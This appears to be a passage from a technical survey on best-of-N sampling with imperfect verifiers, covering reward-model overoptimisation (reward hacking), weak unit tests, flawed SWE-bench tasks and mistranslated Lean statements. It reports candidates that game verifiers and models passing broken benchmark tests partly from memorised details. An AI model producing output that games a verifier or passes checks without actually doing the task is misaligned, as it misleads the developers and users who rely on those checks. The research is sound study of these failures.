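The formulas assume independent candidates, a fixed verifier and a single problem. Candidates are independent when each is sampled separately from the same prompt, but not in beam search, where they can share their first steps.

"Fixed" means that the verifier's error rates stay the same, but they may change if the generator does. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong MATH-500 answers from two Llama models. For 16 of the 19, the larger generator's wrong answers passed a given threshold more often than the smaller one's. The difference disappeared after Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A threshold chosen for one generator can therefore let through too many errors from a stronger one.

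Verifier error rates differ between problems, so a benchmark's ceiling, which is the average of its problems' ceilings, generally differs from the ceiling calculated from the average error rates. Suppose two problems both have p = 5% and a true-positive rate of 90%, but the verifier never accepts a wrong answer to one and accepts 10% of wrong answers to the other. Their ceilings are 100% and 32%, which average 66%. The pooled false-positive rate is 5%, which gives a ceiling of 48.6% in the formula.

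Here pooling makes the ceiling look too low. It can also make an improvement look too large when the verifier's errors depend on how hard the problem is. Iyengar found this for model judges on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. With 64 candidates per question, using nine judge calls per candidate instead of one added 4.8 points. A forecast based on pooled error rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points, while one that kept each question's candidates and judge verdicts together predicted 4.6.

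These differences also make average curves hard to interpret. Sarkar and Baichoo plotted best-of-N accuracy separately for 60 MATH-500 questions, with answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scores from one reward model. The curves for single questions ranged from 0 to 100%, while the benchmark average rose smoothly. Across 185 sets of scored candidates, about three quarters of the variance in whether the returned answer was correct at N = 64 came from differences between questions. At that N, the system gets many questions right nearly every time it draws new samples, and others wrong nearly every time.

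## Overoptimisation: when more samples make the returned answer worse

As N grows, best-of-N returns candidates with higher and higher verifier scores. Selection accuracy levels off if the highest-scoring candidates are right about as often as those just below them, and it falls if they are right less often. Researchers call this fall overoptimisation or reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

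### One deceptive candidate in a thousand

Suppose that 20% of a generator's candidates for a problem are correct and score 0.8. Another 79.9% are ordinary wrong answers that score 0.3, and the last 0.1% are deceptive wrong answers that score 0.95. Best-of-N is right if the pool contains a correct candidate and no deceptive one. A pool has no deceptive candidates with probability 0.999^N, and it has only ordinary wrong ones with probability 0.799^N, so

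selection accuracy = 0.999^N − 0.799^N

The table also gives a harder problem, where only 1% of candidates are correct, 0.1% are deceptive and the scores are the same.

| N | Coverage, 20% correct | Best-of-N, 20% correct | Coverage, 1% correct | Best-of-N, 1% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 89% | 88% | 10% | 9% |
| 25 | 99.6% | 97% | 22% | 22% |
| 100 | 100% | 90% | 63% | 57% |
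| 400 | 100% | 67% | 98% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 37% | 100% | 37% |

On the easier problem, accuracy peaks at 97% with 24 samples. Beyond about 1,600 samples, best-of-N does worse than a single sample, although the pool almost certainly contains hundreds of correct candidates. On the harder problem, accuracy peaks at 72% with 239 samples, so no single N maximises accuracy on both.

On the easier problem, the area under this verifier's ROC curve is 99.9%, but accuracy still approaches zero as samples are added, because the deceptive candidates score 0.95 and the correct ones score 0.8. The curve's slope at the origin is therefore zero. If the deceptive candidates also scored 0.8, accuracy would approach 99.5%. If instead another 0.05% of candidates were correct and scored 0.95, accuracy would fall toward one third.

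*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The question asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 100 pounds. One candidate halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and answered 50. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000 candidates, apparently because it was long and set out its steps in detail.

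### What random scoring errors can and cannot do

A decline can also have causes other than deceptive candidates. Suppose again that correct candidates score 1 plus random noise and wrong ones score 0 plus the same kind of noise. Without the extra point, every candidate would be equally likely to rank first, and best-of-N would be exactly as accurate as a single sample. The extra point can only move first place from a wrong candidate to a correct one, so noise unrelated to correctness never pushes best-of-N below single-sample accuracy.

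If noise in the verifier's scores is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than in a normal distribution, accuracy can rise with more samples and then fall back toward the share of candidates that are correct. For example, suppose 20% of candidates are correct, and the verifier gives correct candidates a score of 1 and incorrect ones 0, plus noise from a Cauchy distribution, which is heavy-tailed, with a scale of 0.1. A candidate that scores 1 is then correct 96% of the time. This drops to 50% at a score of 2, 24% at 10, and 20% at 100, because a score that high is almost entirely noise.

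Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They model a candidate's score as its true quality plus an independent error, and keep only the candidates that score above a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the quality, the average quality of the kept candidates returns to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. If the error's tail shrinks faster than exponentially and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the kept candidates instead rises without limit.

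Measurements by Kwa and colleagues suggest that heavy tails are not usually the problem. A 7-billion-parameter reward model gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model. A smaller OpenAssistant reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, did the same, though only on random strings of tokens. Light-tailed scores make heavy-tailed errors unlikely, but they do not make the errors independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably are not independent. The laundry solution illustrates why, since the features that raised its score had nothing to do with whether Raymond's share was right.

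### Experiments with a "gold" reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of the decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human preference labels were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judgement. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses to general instructions. They then selected responses by proxy score and measured their gold score.

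As N grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. The curve depends on the divergence K, which measures how far selection shifts the returned responses away from what the generator normally writes. For best-of-N, the standard formula is

K = log N − (N − 1)/N

with the natural logarithm, so K is 1.4 for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. The average gold score, relative to a single sample, followed

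gold score = α·√K − β·K

where α and β are positive numbers fitted to each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

The gold score peaks where √K = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it reaches its peak of 1 at about 150 samples. It then declines slowly and is still 0.66 at 60,000 samples. The position of the peak, however, depends heavily on the quality of the proxy. Halving β moves it from 150 samples to about 24 million, far beyond any practical N.

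Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues tested proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters and found that α and β changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of proxy size. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Generator size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same K.

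They also considered whether noise could explain the results. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for higher proxy scores would always raise the gold score, but by less than it raised the proxy score. Since the gold score fell, they attributed the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps.

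Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, the gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The K part comes from picking the largest of many random numbers. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, and for large N, K is close to log N. The M part comes from the limited information in the labels. In the model, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so the labels can at best identify the top one among them.

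This formula describes a plateau rather than a decline, because once K exceeds log M, further sampling cannot raise the limit on the gain. A real proxy may do worse than the limit. More data helps slowly; if the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score it reached with up to 8,192 samples. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth.

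Both studies measure preference scores rather than correctness. A gold model can give a high score to a wrong solution, and a gain of one standard deviation in its score does not correspond to any particular gain on MATH. The studies are therefore better evidence about how the decline depends on the verifier than about where it begins for mathematics or code.

### Why best-of-N has a critical N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive limits that apply to correctness as well. Each candidate y has a true reward r*(y), such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the verifier gives it an estimated reward r(y). The verifier's mean squared error on a problem is

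ε² = average of (r(y) − r*(y))² over the generator's candidates

They compare the system with an ideal one that returns good answers more often than the generator does. How far the ideal system departs from the generator is measured by C, the average, over the ideal system's answers, of

(ideal system's probability of the answer) / (generator's probability of the answer)

Huang and colleagues call C "coverage", but it differs from pass@N because it doesn't depend on the number of samples, and a high C means that good answers are rare. If the ideal system returns only correct answers, in the same proportions as the generator writes them, each becomes 1/p times as likely, where p is the chance that a single sample is correct. C is then 1/p, or 20 for a problem with p = 5%.

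Even with unlimited samples, verifier error limits every selection method. For any method there is a case, consistent with the given ε² and C, in which its average reward falls short of the ideal system's by at least

¼·√(C·ε²)

With C = 20 and ε² = 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.11.

Best-of-N also has N chances to draw any particular answer, so it can return that answer up to N times as often as a single sample would. The mean squared error on the returned answer can therefore be up to N times the single-sample value, ε², and the average error can be up to √(N·ε²). If ε² is 0.0001, the limit on the average error is 0.1 for 100 samples and 1 for 10,000, which is too high to guarantee anything.

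More samples also make it likelier that the pool contains a good answer. For rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most a constant times

C·log(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²)

provided that N is large enough compared with C. The first term shrinks as N grows and the second increases, so beyond a critical N the guarantee gets worse. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall really does grow like the second term. These are worst cases, so they prove that best-of-N can decline, not that it will do so with a given verifier.

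Mean squared error can also be a poor guide to the danger. In the example with 20% correct candidates, the deceptive answers cause the whole decline but contribute only about 1% of ε². Scoring every ordinary wrong answer 0 instead of 0.3 would remove 89% of ε² without changing any selection. Sriraman and Block (2026) make a related criticism in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, noting that multiplying all scores by a constant changes the squared error but not the ranking that best-of-N uses. They instead measure how often the verifier and the true reward disagree about which of two candidates is better. By that standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to the best possible method, but its results still get worse when N is too large.

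For answers that are simply right or wrong, the two analyses agree. Every correct answer is under-represented by the same factor, 1/p, and the chance that N samples include no correct answer shrinks exponentially with N. Setting N to roughly 1/p times a logarithm gets close to the lower bound. This N is hard to choose in practice because p differs from problem to problem and is unknown when the system is in use.

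### Selection that does not chase the highest score

Huang and colleagues propose a method called inference-time pessimism, which separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It works as follows:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find a cutoff λ such that the average of max(0, r(y) − λ) over all candidates equals a chosen number β.
3. Give each candidate the weight max(0, r(y) − λ), so that anything below the cutoff gets zero.
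4. Go through the candidates and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first one accepted.

In the example with 20% correct candidates, β = 0.06 gives a cutoff of about 0.5. Correct candidates then have a weight of 0.3 and deceptive ones 0.45. A deceptive candidate is still favoured over any single correct one, but only by half, and there are 200 times as many correct ones. The returned answer is right with probability

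(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.001 × 0.45) = 99.3%

and this does not fall as N grows. Best-of-1,000 gets 37% on the same problem. The choice of β matters, because a β below 0.00015 would raise the cutoff above 0.8 and leave only deceptive candidates. With a suitable β, the method's shortfall matches the general lower bound up to a constant factor, and for any fixed β its guarantee holds however many more samples the system draws.

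Huang and colleagues tested the method with four reward models and about 20,000 responses per problem. The table shows GSM8K results for the weakest reward model, OASST (an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters), and for ArmoRM, which Brown and colleagues also used. The figures are relative changes from single-sample accuracy, so a rise from 50% to 55% appears as +10%.

| Generator | OASST, best-of-8,192 | OASST, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-8,192 | ArmoRM, pessimism |
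|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Best-of-8,192 with OASST was worse than a single sample for all four generators. Noise unrelated to correctness cannot cause that, so OASST's errors must have favoured wrong answers on at least some problems. The pessimistic selection rule removed the loss but gained little, even though Huang and colleagues report its results at the best β. Replacing OASST with ArmoRM helped far more than changing the selection rule, and with ArmoRM the pessimistic rule was slightly to substantially worse than plain best-of-N.

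Sriraman and Block suggest the simpler rule of choosing at random from a fixed top fraction of the candidates. With 1,000 candidates for the easier problem in the example, the top 10% contains on average one deceptive candidate and about 99 correct ones, so the returned answer is right 99% of the time. On the harder problem, the top 10% consists mostly of ordinary wrong answers, and the returned answer is right only 10% of the time. As with β, a setting that protects against deceptive candidates on one problem can lose most of the benefit of selection on another.

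Yu, Wu and Block instead penalise individual candidates that look unusual. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical responses. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar responses, and the system subtracts a multiple of this error from the score. The wrong laundry solution dropped from first place to 996th. On GSM8K, accuracy with 512 samples rose from 71.5% to 81.1%. Some of that gain may come from favouring responses in the required answer format, which the laundry solution did not follow. The penalty could also lower accuracy on problems where the only correct solution is unusual.

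### How often accuracy falls in practice

With small general reward models, the decline can begin within a few hundred samples. Yu, Wu and Block used OASST to select among answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Benchmark | Peak accuracy | Accuracy with 512 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell as samples increased with two reward models from 2025, which have 0.6 billion and about 1 billion parameters. *RoBoN* (2025) reports significant declines in best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 and another mathematics set, in tests with up to 256 samples. With the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained specifically for GSM8K, accuracy declined only after 400 samples.

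Stronger verifiers usually fare better. Huang and colleagues tested each reward model on 11 combinations of generator and benchmark. With 8,192 samples, OASST ended below single-sample accuracy in 9 of them, though several of these losses were within the margin of error. The other three reward models ended above single-sample accuracy in all 33 of their tests. Some may have peaked at a smaller number of samples, but in several cases accuracy never declined noticeably. On one GSM8K problem they examined closely, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer, so more samples could only help. Accuracy with ArmoRM also levelled off rather than declined in the MATH experiment of Brown and colleagues, and with the process reward model of Lightman and colleagues, accuracy was still rising at 1,860 samples.

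*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless describes the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-N. Accuracy never falls if a higher score always means a better chance of being correct, so the decline cannot be inevitable for every verifier. Declines are also probably less common than the published cases suggest. For example, Yu, Wu and Block chose OASST partly because it was a strong baseline for demonstrating the effect.

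A plateau in the average can, however, hide declines on individual problems. Suppose a benchmark has three problems like the harder one in the example for every problem like the easier one. Going from 100 to 400 samples lowers the success rate by 23 points on the easier problems and raises it by 8 on the harder ones, so the average barely moves, from 65.7% to 66.1%. A developer who tested only those two sample sizes would see a plateau and miss a peak of 74% at about 210 samples.

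When a system draws a few dozen candidates and scores them with a reasonably strong verifier, accuracy is more likely to plateau than to decline. A decline becomes a serious risk when the system draws hundreds of samples and its reward model is small or was trained on much easier problems. Developers with labelled problems can find where average accuracy peaks and stop sampling there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* automates this with an algorithm called HedgeTune. Stopping at the peak avoids the loss from further sampling, but it does not recover correct candidates that the verifier ranks too low.

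## Automatic checks: answer keys, unit tests and proof checkers

A learned verifier can give a wrong candidate a high score because of how it is written. Answer keys, unit tests and proof checkers avoid this problem because they apply fixed rules. A common view is therefore that verifier accuracy limits repeated sampling only where such checks are missing, and that in code and formal proof, higher coverage means better performance. Brown and colleagues studied five tasks and counted only GSM8K and MATH as lacking tools for automatic verification.

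For this view to hold, the system must be able to run the check while it is choosing an answer, and the candidates that pass must be ones the user would want. Each kind of check can also accept something else:

| Check | What it examines | What it can wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The final answer | A right answer reached by invalid reasoning |
| Unit tests | The program's output on chosen inputs | A program that fails on other inputs |
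| Proof checker | Every inference in the proof | A valid proof of a statement that does not say what the user meant |

### Answer keys

An answer key accepts the widest range of bad candidates because it checks only the final answer. *Mining or Synthesis?* gives an example in which a is the integer part of √2, b is the decimal part, and the question asks for a and 1/b. One candidate by a Llama model calculated 1/b as 2.42, drifted into strings of unrelated words and ended with 2.414, which is correct to three decimals. The key was also incomplete, since it gave 1/b but left out a.

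Since a system in use has no answer key, these errors affect benchmark scores and training labels rather than the choice of an answer.

### Unit tests on short programs

Stroebl and colleagues measured how often unit tests accept wrong programs. They used the original tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, as the verifier. They then checked which programs were correct using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests for the same tasks. They had at least 200 programs from each model per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

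The original tests were often weak. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed were correct. One task is to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but passed the original tests because their lists contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or took too long on large inputs. Programs that passed but were wrong also tended to be less readable, for example because they didn't follow instructions about naming and comments.

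Even the extended tests had faults. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP tasks where every program, from any model, that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. The main cause was a comparison function that crashed on large numbers.

Among the programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often, which lowers the maximum accuracy these models can reach through repeated sampling. If 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, no number of attempts will let it match a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt. Many of the weaker models could not match a single sample from GPT-4o, however many attempts they were allowed.

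The models in this study are old, the strongest being GPT-4o, and current models have little left to gain on HumanEval. The results are therefore weak evidence of how far today's small models are behind today's large ones, but the argument applies to any pair of models that share an imperfect test suite.

Iyengar analysed the same programs and found an apparently opposite result. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong programs that pass, rose with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Its rank correlation with single-sample accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP. A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs fail only on unusual inputs.

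Both results can be true because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, and they have the false-positive rates that Iyengar found for GPT-4o and Vicuna-7B. Of 1,000 programs from the strong model, 900 are correct and 31 of the 100 wrong ones pass, so 3% of the passing programs are wrong. Of 1,000 programs from the weak model, 100 are correct and about 14 of the 900 wrong ones pass, so 12% of the passing programs are wrong.

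A similar rise in the false-positive rate of reward models disappeared once Iyengar set a separate acceptance threshold for each generator. Test suites have no such threshold, so developers have to write more tests to keep the false-positive rate down as generators improve.

### Why a late pass is less credible

On a single problem, a candidate that passes on the tenth attempt is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. Across many problems, however, candidates that pass on later attempts come mostly from hard problems, where a larger share of passing candidates are wrong.

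Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model, using figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It solves 87% of its attempts on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% on the hard ones, which make up 42%. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of the wrong ones. They therefore reject an attempt on a hard task with probability 0.87 × 0.75 = 0.65, and an attempt on an easy task with probability 0.13 × 0.75 = 0.10. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a task is hard after k rejections is

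0.42 · 0.65^k / (0.42 · 0.65^k + 0.58 · 0.10^k)

| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard, given the earlier rejections | Chance that a program passing on this attempt is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 38% |

From the third attempt on, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right.

Whether the system should keep trying depends on the cost of a wrong program. Suppose a correct program is worth 1, returning nothing is worth 0, and returning a wrong program costs c. Another attempt is then worthwhile only if a program that passes on it is correct with probability above c/(1 + c). For c = 1 this is 50%, so the system should stop after two attempts. For c = 2 it is 67%, so the system should make only one. If c is above about 5, even the first attempt is not worth making. The table shows what happens if the system returns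 the first program that passes:

| Attempts allowed | Correct program | Wrong program | Nothing | Value, c = 1 | Value, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 12% | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| No limit | 72% | 28% | 0% | 0.43 | 0.15 |

(The paper's formula for the value of an attempt uses the updated shares of easy and hard tasks in one place where the original shares belong. Correcting this changes the values but not the best number of attempts.)

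Stroebl and colleagues also measured the best number of attempts directly, by replaying 200 programs per task in random order. When they set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. It was often below 10 at other ratios too, though much higher for some models when errors did little harm. If wrong programs are harmless, extra attempts do no harm. That assumption may be reasonable when a person will review the code anyway, but not when a bug could create a security hole.

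Solutions that pass only after more attempts are also less reliable in mathematics. *Mining or Synthesis?* had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each problem and checked them against an answer key. It grouped the problems by how many attempts the model took to produce both a matching and a non-matching answer. Three people with mathematics PhDs then reviewed 100 matching solutions from each group, without knowing which group a solution came from. Two language models judged 1,000 from each group.

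| Attempts needed | Judged wrong by people | By DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | By Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is probably real. The language models found the same trend but rejected far fewer solutions than the mathematicians did. The mathematicians' rejection rates are all well above the 6 invalid solutions in 105 that Brown and colleagues found on GSM8K, perhaps because the problems were harder or the reviewers stricter. These rates suggest that lucky answers can make up a large part of measured coverage on problems a model often fails.

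In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) propose that a system with many problems to solve attempt each one once, remove those that pass, and repeat with the rest. They prove that this solves more problems on a given budget than working on each problem until it is solved. The advantage remains with an imperfect verifier if its false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than 1. In the Llama example, the verifier accepts a correct program on 56% of first attempts and a wrong one on 11%. On second attempts at tasks that have already failed once, it accepts a correct program 26% of the time and a wrong one 19% of the time.

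### Tests that reject correct solutions

Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had flaky tests, which can give different results for the same patch (a proposed change to the code). Some of these tests occasionally failed the benchmark's reference solution. Two of the problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. A patch that did not sort the items passed on some runs and failed on others, so repeated sampling gave it more chances to pass by luck. Leaving out the flaky problems made little difference to the overall results.

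In CodeContests, 35 of 122 problems with correct Python solutions in the dataset had tests that rejected at least one of those solutions. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use invalid inputs, such as zero where the problem requires a positive number.

When tests reject some correct programs, it takes more samples to get a correct one accepted. If the tests also accept some wrong programs, rejecting correct ones also lowers the highest precision that repeated sampling can reach.

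Later audits found similar faults in newer benchmarks. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. One test suite imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a valid fix with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

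The 59.4% applies only to problems chosen because a model struggled with them. Even if all the others are sound, about 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, or 16%. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed, which now looks too low.

The best models reportedly leave at most 20 of the 500 problems unsolved, so they must pass at least 62 of the 82 faulty ones, which OpenAI describes as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model. Either many of the faults are less serious than the reviewers thought, or models have learned details that the descriptions omit. OpenAI found evidence for the second explanation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning reproduced from memory a required parameter, `edit_only`, from the release notes of a later version of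 the software. A pass on such a test may reflect a model's memory more than its ability to fix bugs.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Researchers working with AI agents confirmed 200 of them as broken, and software engineers confirmed 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best pass rate had by then reached 80.3%, so if that estimate is right, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least about 10% of the benchmark.

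### Patches that pass but are wrong

Most of the faults that OpenAI's audits found make a benchmark too strict, but a test suite that lets incomplete fixes pass is more dangerous when tests are used to select among samples. In SWE-Bench Pro, the agent-assisted review identified this as the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers identified it in 9.4%. Both reviews covered only tasks that the filter had flagged, so they may have missed other tasks with this fault.

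Studies that add stronger tests find many wrong patches. *UTBoost* (2025) uses a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench. It found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passing. Correcting these affected 40.9% of leaderboard entries for SWE-bench Lite and 24.4% for SWE-bench Verified. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) also examines patches that pass the tests without doing what the developers wanted.

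*SWE-ABS* (2026) estimates that one in five patches counted as correct is wrong. If this held for a model with a score of 80%, its true score would be about 64%. In a sample of 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed stronger tests, 46 had faulty logic and 29 fixed the main case but missed related ones. The other 25 mixed up data types or mishandled boundary cases such as empty input.

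A patch can also work correctly and still be unacceptable. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches by AI agents. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the approval rates for AI patches by 68%, so that a rate of 34%, for example, counted as 50%.

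After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, while others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The share of passing patches that behave wrongly is therefore probably below half, which is consistent with the *SWE-ABS* estimate of one in five. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents could not revise their patches after feedback, though human contributors normally do. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Sampling more patches and running the same tests would not fix them, because the tests do not check whether code is well written.

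### Choosing a patch without the grading tests

The 56% coverage on SWE-bench Lite in 250 attempts also assumes that the system can use the benchmark's own tests to pick a patch. OpenAI explains that these tests are hidden from the model and come in two sets. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. The second set contains regression tests, which pass before and after the fix and check that nothing else has broken.

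For a new issue in a real project, only the regression tests are likely to exist. They can eliminate harmful patches, but a patch that changes nothing passes all of them. To check whether a patch fixes the issue, the system has to write new tests or use another verifier, such as a model judge, and either can be wrong.

Iyengar tested one such judge on patches from a 32-billion-parameter agent for 492 SWE-bench Verified issues. With one patch per issue, returning only patches the judge rated 0.5 or higher lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and there were no others to return. A planning method calibrated on labelled issues used no judge for one patch per issue, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. Strict checking is therefore more useful when the system has several candidates to choose from.

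### Proof checkers and the formal statement

Lean's proof checker is sound because a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of the logic. Its false-positive rate relative to the formal statement is zero, so the precision ceiling is 100% even on problems that the generator almost never solves.

Lean lets an author fill a missing step with the placeholder `sorry` and add new axioms. A system must reject proofs that use the placeholder or assume anything beyond the standard axioms. It must also keep the generator from changing the statement to be proved.

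A checker may fail to accept a correct proof, for example because it runs out of time. Stroebl and colleagues consider this a smaller problem, since the system can generate more proofs. If the checker accepts only half of the correct proofs of a hard problem, the system needs about twice as many samples. In formal proof, coverage therefore translates into performance, at least when someone has already written the right formal statement.

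Most questions are first written in ordinary language. Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal mathematics into Lean so that a proof checker can verify it, but the translation can be wrong. For instance, subtraction on the natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a statement that looks right on paper may mean something else in Lean. A translator might also write conditions that no number can satisfy. Any conclusion then follows from them, and the checker correctly accepts a proof that is irrelevant to the original problem.

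Questions whose answer is a value are also easy to mistranslate into formal statements. For example, a question about how many ways some objects can be arranged might become "there is a number k equal to the number of arrangements". This statement is true, but a proof can define k as that number without counting anything. A useful statement has to name a specific value or restrict the form of the answer.

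Repeated sampling cannot correct a bad translation, and it can make bad translations more common among the statements that get proved. Suppose a system translates many hard problems and gets 90% of the translations right. Within its budget, it proves 5% of the correctly translated statements but 50% of the mistranslated ones, because many of those are trivial. Out of 1,000 translations, it proves 45 of the 900 correct ones and 50 of the 100 wrong ones. More than half of its proofs are then of the wrong statement, even though every proof is valid, so a surprisingly easy proof of a hard problem is a good reason to recheck the translated statement.

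The same risk exists when a proof checker verifies software. Unlike unit tests, a proof can cover every possible input, but it covers only the properties in the specification. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Similarly, a proof that a program never makes a memory error does not show that its results are correct.

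Checking a formal statement or specification still takes human judgement, but the work does not grow with the number of samples. A person can read the statement once, and the system can then try thousands of proofs of it.

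## Spending more on verification: what it recovers and what remains

Most questions have no formal statement for a proof checker to check, so a system has to rely on reward models and model judges, which make mistakes. Developers can give these verifiers more compute by letting them reason at length, running them many times or combining several. This can recover much of the selection gap, but some of it has remained in all the main experiments so far.

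### Verifiers that reason before judging

An outcome reward model scores a solution directly. A generative verifier first writes out its check of the solution, then gives a verdict such as "Yes" or "No". Its score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" after this reasoning. A system can average the scores from several checks of one solution. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) reports that this approach works better than verifiers that score solutions directly.

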